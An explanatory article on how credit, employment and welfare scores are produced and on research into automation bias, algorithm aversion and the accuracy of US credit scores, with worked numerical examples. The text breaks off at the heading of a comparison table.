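# Machine scores of creditworthiness, employability and civic conduct, and the risk of deferring to them

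## How machines score people, and what deferring to a score means

A machine score is a number, grade or yes/no recommendation about a person that a computer produces from rules or a statistical model. Banks and card companies use such scores to judge whether someone will repay. Some employers use them to choose among applicants, some welfare offices use them to sort jobseekers or select benefit claimants for further review, and some Chinese cities have given residents points for their conduct. The score often goes to someone, such as a loan officer or caseworker, who can follow it or decide otherwise.

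A loan officer who follows a wrong score may turn away a customer who would have repaid in full, while one who overrules a right score may lend to somebody who never pays. Which mistake is more common, and which does more harm, depends on how accurate the score is and on what the officer knows beyond the data that went into it.

Programs score people in three main ways. They apply rules that people wrote, add up points whose values were fitted to past cases, or run a model learned from a large body of data. Lending and card payments provide examples of all three.

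### Rules written down from experts

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules its builders collected from human experts or officials. American Express built a well-known one, the Authorizer's Assistant, in the late 1980s. The company's computers already handled most card charges automatically, but some went to an employee, the authorizer, who had to approve or decline them quickly. According to Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, this usually happened because the cardholder had not yet paid any earlier charges, or because the size or frequency of the charges suggested fraud.

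For each of these charges, the program gathered the cardholder's past transactions and other facts from up to 13 databases, according to Harvard's *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*. It could also supply polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then displayed an assessment of the cardholder's creditworthiness and a recommendation to approve or decline the charge. Another screen listed the conclusions behind the assessment, each with a short statement of the company policy that justified it. An invented example is a rule that recommends approval if the charge is four times the cardholder's usual spending and the cardholder has paid every bill on time for two years. Hernandez (2001), in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, quotes a company director who put the core application at over 3,000 rules and the whole system at about 35,000.

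*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), written by the company's own staff, reports that the program resolved some of the referred charges automatically and sent the rest to a human authorizer with its advice. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, by contrast, said the computer would "decide" whether a cardholder could buy, say, a $5,000 Oriental rug. The share resolved automatically may have been large, since the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's credited the system with the work of 700 authorizers, though that is a trade-press figure.

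The Credit Assistant, a sister program, went into use across the United States in December 1991. It advised analysts who reviewed accounts that the company's statistical models had picked out as risky, and its advice ranged from another look in several weeks to cancelling the card. Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to settle a case, but the program gathered and summarised the data and recommended an action in one. When work piled up, managers could use a control panel to move the boundary between advice and decision, letting the program settle certain cases without an analyst. The program's rules also selected which account facts to display with its advice, so an analyst who checked the advice against the screen was checking it partly against facts the program had chosen.

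Kingston reports that in validation testing the Authorizer's Assistant authorized 96.5% of transactions correctly, against an average of 85% for human authorizers. He does not say what counted as correct. The standard could have been company policy, the opinion of the most experienced authorizers, or whether the cardholder eventually paid. The choice matters because the system's rules came from experts, so agreement with experts would show that the builders copied them faithfully, but not whether the experts were right.

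An ordinary authorizer who agrees with senior authorizers less often than a program does could still be the better judge of who will pay. Suppose the senior authorizers judged every test case and were right about who would pay 90% of the time. A program that matched their decisions in 96.5% of cases would be right between 86.5% and 93.5% of the time, depending on whether it differed from them when they were right or when they were wrong. An ordinary authorizer who matched them in 85% of cases would be right between 75% and 95% of the time. Only a comparison with later payments could show which was the better judge, and declined charges have no later payments to compare.

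Kingston also names a weakness that validation test scores would not reveal. The program could not use what a person might infer from the name of the shop or restaurant, and it could not make allowances for a cardholder who explained that his wife had just given birth prematurely. Such facts, which are hard to put into a database, are called soft information, and they are the main reason for keeping a human in the decision.

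### Points fitted to past borrowers

A scorecard is a table that gives points for each fact about a person and adds them up. Its weights come from the records of earlier borrowers, not from experts' rules. The idea predates expert systems. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, traces it to David Durand of the National Bureau of Economic Research, who in 1941 used a statistical test to find how good and bad loans differed. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company around the method in 1956. Two years later they sent a proposal to the 50 biggest lenders and got one reply. Retail chains adopted scoring in the 1960s, card lenders after 1974 and mortgage lenders after 1995.

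A statistician builds a scorecard from past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows. The statistician looks for the weights that bring the weighted sum of each borrower's characteristics closest to that borrower's outcome. The lender then applies the same weights to a new applicant. The resulting sum represents a probability, and lenders can report it on any scale.

Take, as an illustration, a scale on which 600 points correspond to odds of 30 to 1 that the person repays, and on which every 20 additional points double the odds. The rule is then

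odds of repayment = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)

and the share of people who default is 1 / (1 + odds). At 600 points that is 1 in 31, or 3.2%. At 620 points the odds are 60 to 1 and the default rate is 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |

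The score follows the logarithm of the odds of repayment (on this scale, about 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds)), so adding points multiplies the odds. If five years in the same job earn an applicant 20 points more than a few months would, those years double the odds, whatever else is in the file. Two such facts together quadruple them. Readers can easily misjudge risk by taking the points at face value, because the same difference in points can mean very different changes in risk. The default rate is 5.5 percentage points lower at 580 than at 560, but less than one percentage point lower at 640 than at 620.

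In the table, 30 of every 31 people with a middling score of 600 repay. A lender who refuses everyone with that score turns away 30 good payers for each defaulter avoided.

Adding up points makes scoring less realistic. Rona-Tas notes that an additive model gives owning a home the same weight in a village as in New York City, and income the same weight at age 20 as at 55. Most models also treat borrowers as independent of one another, although a factory closing can hurt the finances of its workers and the town's shopkeepers together. The score concerns only one defined event, usually a failure to pay on schedule, so a low score is not a judgement of the borrower's character or even of their profitability to the lender. Rona-Tas reports that about two in five American cardholders clear their balance every month and use the card for free, while lenders make their money from people who carry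 large balances.

A machine-learned model loosens the first of these restrictions. It can use thousands of variables instead of a short table, so the effect of one fact can depend on many others, and the computer finds those dependencies in the data without anyone writing them down. American Express moved toward such models for fraud detection. Ash Gupta, then its head of global credit risk, said that models trained on over $1 trillion of annual transactions had proved far more accurate than the hand-written if-then rules of the 1980s and 1990s, and that staff could retrain them faster, as Harvard reports. Gupta was judging his own company's investment, and his account is little evidence about loans that run for years, because a firm often learns much sooner whether it was right about fraud.

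The larger change for the person who receives the score is that a model with thousands of interacting variables has no table showing where an applicant lost points. A loan officer can see from a scorecard that an applicant lost points for a short time at the present address, and may know that the applicant moved to care for a parent. Frequent retraining adds a second difficulty, because an officer who has learned where last year's model tended to err cannot assume that this year's model errs in the same places.

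Even among simple statistical methods, the choice of method changes the result for many applicants. Rona-Tas ran three standard methods on the same British data. All three agreed on 63% of cases, but about a fifth of those shared classifications were wrong. For 38% of cases, the classification depended on the method. A second score that agrees with the first is therefore weaker support than it seems, particularly when both are based on the same data.

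### The cut-off and its two errors

Lenders turn scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes, for example from refusal to approval. Any cut-off produces two kinds of error: false refusals of people who would have repaid or performed well, and false approvals of people who then default or perform badly. A stricter cut-off reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. Rona-Tas found that the increase was large in his British data, where most borrowers were good. When he lowered the threshold for classing someone as bad from a 50% chance of default to 10%, the great majority of people fell on the wrong side of it.

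Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default and 900 would repay. A lender uses a model's cut-off to refuse 200 of them, of whom 60 would have defaulted and 140 would have repaid (false refusals). Of the 800 it approves, 40 default (false approvals). The cut-off halves the default rate among borrowers, from 10% to 5%, but seven in ten of the people refused would have repaid.

Counting correct decisions is a poor way to judge this model. It sorts 820 people correctly, but a lender who approved everybody would sort 900 correctly. The model is worth using only because a default costs more than a good loan brings in. Refusing the 200 avoids 60 defaults and forgoes 140 good loans, which makes the lender better off if one default costs more than about 2.3 times the profit on one good loan.

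A loan officer now reviews the refusals and overturns 50 of them. Each reversal is an override, a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. If the officer picks the 50 applicants at random, they will resemble the refused group as a whole, so 15 will default and 35 will repay. An officer with useful information, perhaps about why a payment was late, might choose 50 people of whom only 5 default and 45 repay. The table compares the outcomes, assuming that a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses five.

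| What the lender does | Loans made | Defaults | Default rate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 400 |
| Follows the cut-off | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 560 |
| Overturns 50 refusals at random | 850 | 55 | 6.5% | 520 |
| Overturns 50 refusals with useful information | 850 | 45 | 5.3% | 580 |

Both officers overrode the model 50 times, but one lost the lender 40 units while the other gained it 20. The result depends on which cases the officer picks, so the override rate alone is not enough to judge whether the overrides were wise. At these costs, the officer comes out ahead if no more than 8 of the 50 borrowers default, compared with the 15 expected if the officer picked at random.

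An officer can also override the model by refusing people it would approve, but these overrides are harder to get right. Only 5% of the approved group will default, so refusing 50 of them at random would catch two or three defaulters and lose the lender 47 or 48 good customers. To break even, the officer would have to find at least nine defaulters among the 50, more than three times as many as chance would yield.

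Early research on overrides in lending concluded that officers tended to be mistaken when they accepted applicants whom the model had rejected. Rona-Tas finds the test unconvincing because it left out cases where officers refused applicants whom the model would have accepted, and because it compared the overridden cases with the average borrower. He argues that they should be compared with borrowers who scored just above the model's cut-off. The example of the imaginary lender supports his argument. The well-informed officer's 50 borrowers default at a rate of 10%, twice the rate of the 800 whom the model approved, so the early studies' method would make that officer look like a liability even though the lender is 20 units better off.

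Real lenders never see most of this table. They learn about the 40 false approvals when the borrowers stop paying, but they can't identify the 140 false refusals, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this selection bias, and Rona-Tas considers it unsolved. A lender could approve everyone for a while and watch, but that is expensive, and the people who apply when there is no screening may differ from those who apply when there is. Rona-Tas also records an argument from advocates of scoring that loan officers lean towards pessimism because their bosses examine the bad loans they approved and never the good ones they turned away. An officer in that position has little reason to overturn a machine's refusal.

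### Deference, adaptation and agreement

A decision-maker defers to a machine when they adopt its verdict in place of their own judgement, whether or not the verdict is right. The term does not imply blame. In the example, an officer with no information beyond the score serves the lender best by deferring every time.

There is also a general case for deferring to statistics. Rona-Tas cites a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method predicted better in up to half of them and the humans in up to one in seven, depending on how large a difference one counts, and the rest were roughly equal. Only five of the studies had an economic subject, and the mechanical method led by more than a small margin in only two of those. He found surprisingly little direct evidence either way for lending.

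Deference is a fault when the person had good grounds to decide otherwise. Gsenger and Strle (2021), in *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, review research on how people treat automated advice and apply it to credit scoring. They describe automation bias as the tendency to accept a computer's solution as correct and to ignore or not look for information that contradicts it. It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The authorizer who believes the story about the premature birth but declines the charge because the screen recommends it has committed a commission error if the cardholder would have paid. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

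Adaptation, unlike deference, is a change in the conduct of the people being scored, made to suit the score. Gsenger and Strle mention people who deliberately create data about themselves to obtain a better credit score. Some adaptation is what the lender wants, as when a borrower starts to pay bills on time. Some of it improves the score without changing the risk, and then the weights that statisticians fitted to earlier borrowers no longer describe the new ones. In either case, the applicant changes behaviour without adopting anyone's judgement. A scoring scheme can change the behaviour of thousands of people while the officials who run it hardly defer to it. Officials can also defer to a score that nobody outside the office has heard of, so evidence of adaptation is not evidence of deference, or the reverse.

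Agreement between a person and a machine is weak evidence of deference, and even weaker evidence of bias. A loan officer who never saw the model's output and refused one applicant in five at random would still agree on 68% of cases with a model that also refuses one in five (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two competent judges agree more often than that because they respond to the same facts. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of yes/no cases without consulting each other. A bank whose officers agree with the score 90% of the time can therefore tell little about whether they defer to it unless it knows what they would have decided without it.

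People may also follow a machine's score for reasons other than trust in it, even when they think it is wrong. Gsenger and Strle describe police officers who take the patrol route that a program recommends because they would have to justify any other. Rona-Tas observes that lenders can point to standard procedure when a loan goes bad. By contrast, Gsenger and Strle report that caseworkers at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania tended to change their own risk estimates to match the model's. The files of such an agency would show two matching assessments, and an auditor could easily mistake the caseworker's for independent confirmation of the model's.

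A researcher has to vary the score to separate these possibilities. One method is to have comparable people judge the same files with and without the score. Another is to change only the recommendation in a file and see whether people's decisions change. If the planted recommendation is wrong and the file contains the evidence against it, each person it sways has made a commission error that the researcher can count.

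## The experiments that gave automation bias its name, and later tests

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a flight-simulator experiment that used both of these methods. Some participants had an automated aid and others did not, and the aid sometimes gave wrong advice while the right answer was on the same screen. Mosier and Skitka had already introduced the term "automation bias" for what they were trying to measure.

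The participants were 80 university students. Secondary accounts sometimes call them pilots, probably because the same researchers also studied professional crews. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a separate study in which pilots of aircraft with electronic displays flew simulated flights.

### Inside the simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. Half the students also had a program that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the program was not completely reliable but that the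 gauges and the map were always right.

The program failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no message, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. On the other six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, so a student who followed it would make a commission error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). Only one never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

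Skitka and her co-authors write in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect aid. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided students did better over all 100 events, according to the NASA report.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
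| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains when the other unaided figures are subtracted from the total.)

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events, or 0.13 per event, and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed, or 0.52 per event. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop increasing correct responses overall once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but shutting down the wrong engine is much worse than forgetting to report a waypoint, just as a default costs a lender more than a lost customer.

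The students obeyed the program even when a gauge they knew to be perfect contradicted it. They did not think the program was infallible. They guessed that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, below the actual rate of 94%.

### Why people follow the aid

One explanation is that people are saving effort. Checking a gauge takes attention, and when the aid is nearly always right, most checks reveal no error. A person who notices this checks less often, and eventually acts on a wrong prompt without looking at the gauge that contradicts it.

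Another explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority. In this account, they check the gauge and see the conflict, but side with the computer because it seems to know more than they do. Skitka and her colleagues also suggested that people share responsibility with the aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which interviewed Skitka, people tend to make less effort when they work in a group, and may do the same when their partner is a computer.

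Skitka tested whether people fail to look or look and dismiss what they see by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose the more reliable source. Another 69 students averaged −0.01 on a similar scenario about a car.

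Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the evidence against the computer. The scenarios, however, were an easy test of whether people dismiss such evidence once they have seen it. Each scenario presented both sources and stated how reliable each was, whereas a loan officer rarely knows how often their own hunches are right.

Pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

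The evidence for shared responsibility as a cause is weaker. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they were asked about this after the task, and people who have just relied on a computer to monitor something may say it took over some of their responsibility, whatever their original reason for relying on it.

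Skitka tested ways to get people to check a program's advice, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member, nor an instruction that they must verify the advice, nor the word "Verify" beside each message reliably reduced omission or commission errors. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of times students followed wrong advice from 3.84 out of six with the usual instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. An employer who adds a second signature or a reminder to check the score therefore can't assume that either will work.

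The form of the advice may matter more. Gsenger and Strle report research suggesting that systems that recommend a specific action produce more automation bias than systems that help people analyse the information. On that evidence, a loan officer whose screen says "refuse" is more likely to defer to the machine than one who sees a score and the facts behind it, even if both come from the same model.

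Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Gsenger and Strle add that people detect more failures when a system is not entirely reliable. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its remaining errors harder for users to catch.

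### Measuring the bias

Agreement with a machine is weak evidence of bias, so some researchers record a person's judgement before showing them the machine's answer. They then count the cases in which someone switches from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. Medical researchers call such a case a negative consultation.

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 files alone, a model judges the same files, and the researcher knows who went on to repay.

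| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right alone | 70 | 10 |
| Officer wrong alone | 15 | 5 |

The officer then sees the model's verdicts. The officer adopts the model's verdict in 5 of the 10 files where only the officer was right, and in 9 of the 15 where only the model was right. Agreement rises from 75 files to 89, and correct decisions rise from 80 to 84. The agreement figure alone doesn't show that the officer replaced five correct answers with wrong ones.

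The measure can mislead, depending on the denominator. Five harmful switches are 5% of all files but half of the files in which a harmful switch was possible. A low count also does not prove good judgement. An officer who followed the model every time would make all 10 harmful switches and still be right in 85 files, one more than the officer who made only five.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine had found rates of 6% to 11%. Overall, the 28 experts were still more accurate with the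 AI than without it.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. But no group made both estimates without help. People often give different answers when they estimate the same thing twice, so some of the apparent switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

The experts made half of the estimates under time pressure, which did not make harmful switches more frequent but made the resulting errors larger. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a decision made with a machine's help is therefore poor evidence that they reached it independently.

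For answers on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 20% and settles on 14%, they have moved 40% of the way towards the model's estimate and given the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight is zero if the person ignores the advice and one if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimate of cancer risk.

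A weight near 0.5 on the advice makes sense when the adviser and the person are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. If the machine is much more accurate, 0.5 is too low. The weight measures only how much the advice influenced the person, so a researcher needs to know how good the advice was before calling that influence bias.

### Rejecting the machine, and preferring it

Other experiments found people too reluctant to use a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants made forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they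 had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

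These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the participants faced different choices. Logg's participants could take some of the advice and still decide the answer themselves, while Dietvorst's had to either hand over the whole forecast or keep it, and became averse to the model after seeing it fail. People may accept a machine's advice but refuse to let it decide, so a bank that gives its officers a score to consider might see more deference than one that asks them to give up the decision.

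How much people know about AI may also matter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions in national security settings, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge showed automation bias. The bias levelled off among those with the most. If loan officers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to a scoring system could move some of them from too much suspicion to too much trust.

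People also decide whether to use an algorithm based on cues that have little to do with its accuracy. Gsenger and Strle describe an experiment in which participants could pay $2 for an algorithm's help with a maze that was worth $5 if they solved it within a minute. Some were told that the algorithm was 75% accurate, and others were told how many people used it. Information about its popularity was the most effective in persuading participants to pay for help, and those who took the help performed worst.

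### Effort, attitudes and early errors

One of the largest recent experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested several of these explanations together. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure above it presented as "according to the AI", and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared these figures by hand to control the errors.

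The first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the other half. Given Dietvorst's findings, a run of early errors should have made people more suspicious, but it made no meaningful difference to how they treated the remaining seven figures. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because Dietvorst's participants learned how the model had done, while a worker who failed to spot the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI.

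Some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, accurately cites this result as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra work. But it omits that these workers also rejected fewer figures that were correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the two groups were about equally accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences.

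Lending is a close parallel. A bank that requires a written reason for each override will probably get fewer overrides, both good and bad. Whether the bank gains depends on which kind was more common.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, but it was small (£0.75) and many workers may have thought they couldn't win it.

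Some of the missed errors may have had little to do with deference. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who doesn't understand those rules might make the same mistakes without AI. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't settle this or show how much the suggestions helped or harmed the workers. It does show what changes people's willingness to correct a machine.

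### From the laboratory to banks and public offices

Most of these participants were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) looked at whether this affects the results. Of the studies reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would commit another crime. Two used people with relevant training, but on tasks that were not part of their work. In three, experts did a task that matched their real job, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias reported in the literature may come from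 participants who had no reason to check the advice properly.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on few studies. The groups of five, two and three add up to ten rather than nine, so the survey must have counted at least one study twice or misplaced it. It compared the studies in words, without pooling their results, and the studies differed in more than their participants. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging whether something is true now.

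That last difference matters for lending and welfare. Loan officers know the work and have a stake in the result, like the experts who showed little bias, but they have to predict what a person will do from incomplete information, as in the tasks where the bias was strong. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on a machine most in cases of middling severity, where the evidence is mixed, which in lending means the applicants near the cut-off.

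Experts also sometimes have motives other than being right. An official who must explain every departure from a score has a reason to follow it that an online worker lacks. The students in the simulator had gauges that never failed, while an officer who doubts a credit score has only other imperfect evidence. The officer may also wait years to learn whether the doubt was justified.

So the 65% from the simulator doesn't tell us how often loan officers follow a wrong score, and the weaker bias among experts doesn't show that they rarely do. A bank or welfare office would have to measure this in its own work, for instance by having staff record a verdict on a sample of files before they see the score. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more appropriately when they form their own view first, so such a test would probably understate how much staff defer on an ordinary day.

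## The US consumer credit score: how well it predicts, and for whom

A loan officer who doubts a credit score needs to know how often such scores are wrong, and for which applicants. The evidence on both points is unusually good for the US consumer credit score, because lenders rely on it heavily and researchers have compared it with how millions of borrowers later behaved.

### What the score predicts

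Most American lenders use one of two brands of credit score. FICO, the company that Fair and Isaac founded, launched its best-known score in 1989. The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, are private firms that keep records of most consumer loans. They own a rival score called VantageScore, which dates from 2006. Both scores range from 300 to 850.

A standard score ranks people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next two years (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024, *Credit Scores*). This definition of default excludes people who pay 60 days late and then catch up, and people who stop paying in the third year.

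The score uses only what is in a person's credit report. According to the industry's marketing material, payment history accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, the amounts owed for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types for 10% each. Albanesi and Vamossy write that scoring companies may not use certain facts, including salary, occupation, employment history, race, sex, religion, marital status, age and location. Savings don't count either. Two people with identical payment records can have the same score even if one has a year's income in the bank and the other lost a job last week.

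Albanesi and Vamossy cite an estimate by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, that 11% of consumers have no credit score. These consumers are more likely than others to be young, poor or from a minority.

A credit score ranks a person against other borrowers, but the risk of default at a given score changes with the economy. *Cracking the tape* (2026), an analysis of 46 million mortgages by the actuarial firm Milliman, found much lower default rates at the same scores once it left out loans affected by the pandemic. A loan officer who sees a score of 680 therefore knows roughly where the applicant ranks, but needs other information to estimate the chance of default.

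### How often it ranks two people correctly

The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted, counting a tie as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

For example, three payers with scores of 720, 680 and 610 and two defaulters with scores of 640 and 560 form six pairs of one payer and one defaulter. The payer has the higher score in every pair except 610 against 640, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

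Published values for real scores are close to that. Some companies report the Gini coefficient instead, which converts easily:

AUC = (Gini + 1) / 2

The table includes Gini values from VantageScore's *4.0 Fact Sheet* (2021), converted in this way. They are the seller's own figures.

| Score | Borrowers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score, 2006–2016 | Everyone with a credit report | 0.856 |
| VantageScore 4.0 | New mortgages | 0.877 |
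| VantageScore 4.0 | New car loans | 0.859 |
| VantageScore 4.0 | New credit cards | 0.846 |
| VantageScore 4.0 | New instalment loans | 0.836 |

An AUC of 0.856 means that if we randomly pick one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the defaulter will have the higher score about one time in seven. That is accurate enough to be very useful to a lender with thousands of loans, but it still leaves many mistakes about individual borrowers.

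Part of this accuracy also requires little foresight. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, 7.8% of people were at least 90 days late in a given quarter, and 18.4% were that late at some point in the next eight quarters. So as many as two in five of the "defaulters" may already have been seriously behind on payments when they were scored. A loan officer could easily identify them from their credit files. This may be why VantageScore reports higher values for existing accounts (0.919 for mortgages) than for new ones.

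The AUC also does not measure whether a score predicts the right level of risk. If every borrower becomes twice as likely to default, the ranking and the AUC can both stay the same. Albanesi and Vamossy cite earlier research in which mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores during the housing crisis of 2007–2009. A lender that set its prices by those scores would have lost money, even if the scores ranked people well.

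### Mistakes in the file

A credit score can't be more accurate than the report it is based on. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to find out how accurate credit reports were, and the main results came out in 2012. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* describes how 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from all three credit bureaus with a study associate's help and disputed what they thought was wrong. FICO then rescored the reports, and the FTC compared them before and after the disputes.

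About 26% of the volunteers found at least one error that might affect their score. The FTC later reported that one in five volunteers got a bureau to correct something. According to American Banker's *Federal Study Reviews Credit Report Accuracy*, about 20% of those who had identified errors moved into a better risk tier as a result. That is about 5% of all the volunteers, which matches the FTC's headline figure for people whose errors could cost them more for loans or insurance.

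The bureaus' trade association responded with a press release titled *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. It cited a 2011 study by the Policy and Economic Research Council that found errors harmed consumers' scores less than 1% of the time. Some of the gap between that figure and the FTC's 5% may arise because the FTC counted people with a harmful error in any of their three reports, not individual reports. If each of those people had only one report with a harmful error, the rate would be 1.7% of reports.

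Roughly three-quarters of the volunteers who said they had found an error that might matter got a correction, and one in five of them got a materially better score. So when an applicant tells an officer that the report is wrong, the claim is worth checking, even though most applicants' reports contain no error that would change the decision.

The FTC could count only the errors that people noticed and disputed. Few people would dispute a missing default, so the count mostly missed mistakes in the consumer's favour, which lead to false approvals. The FTC's sixth report, from January 2015, followed up 121 people whose disputes had not been resolved in their favour, and most still believed that their reports contained an error. It was the last in the series that Congress had ordered, so the official figures are now more than a decade old.

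### Short files and noisy scores

A credit report can be free of mistakes and still contain very little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million people to property and marketing data and tested how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted default among mortgage applicants. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

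The gap barely shrank when they trained a separate model for each group or gave these groups more weight in a shared model, which suggests that fitting one formula to the whole population was not the main cause. Differences in credit records explained about half of the gap. People in these groups were more likely to have thin files (few loans or few years of history) and past defaults, and they had fewer types of loan.

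Noise of this kind can hurt a group's members even when it doesn't lower their average score. A long record lets lenders tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one. If each has only two years of history on one card, both may get much the same score, and a lender with a high cut-off will refuse both. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional minority applicants approved would be people whom it had made economic sense to approve all along.

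Albanesi and Vamossy are more hopeful about better formulas. They trained a model combining a neural network with many decision trees on the records of a million households, using the same kind of information as standard scores. For each quarter from 2006 to 2016, they trained the model on data from two years earlier and checked its predictions against what people then did. Its average AUC was 0.906, so it ranked about one pair in eleven wrongly, compared with one in seven for the standard score.

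| Group | Standard score | Machine-learned model |
|---|---|---|
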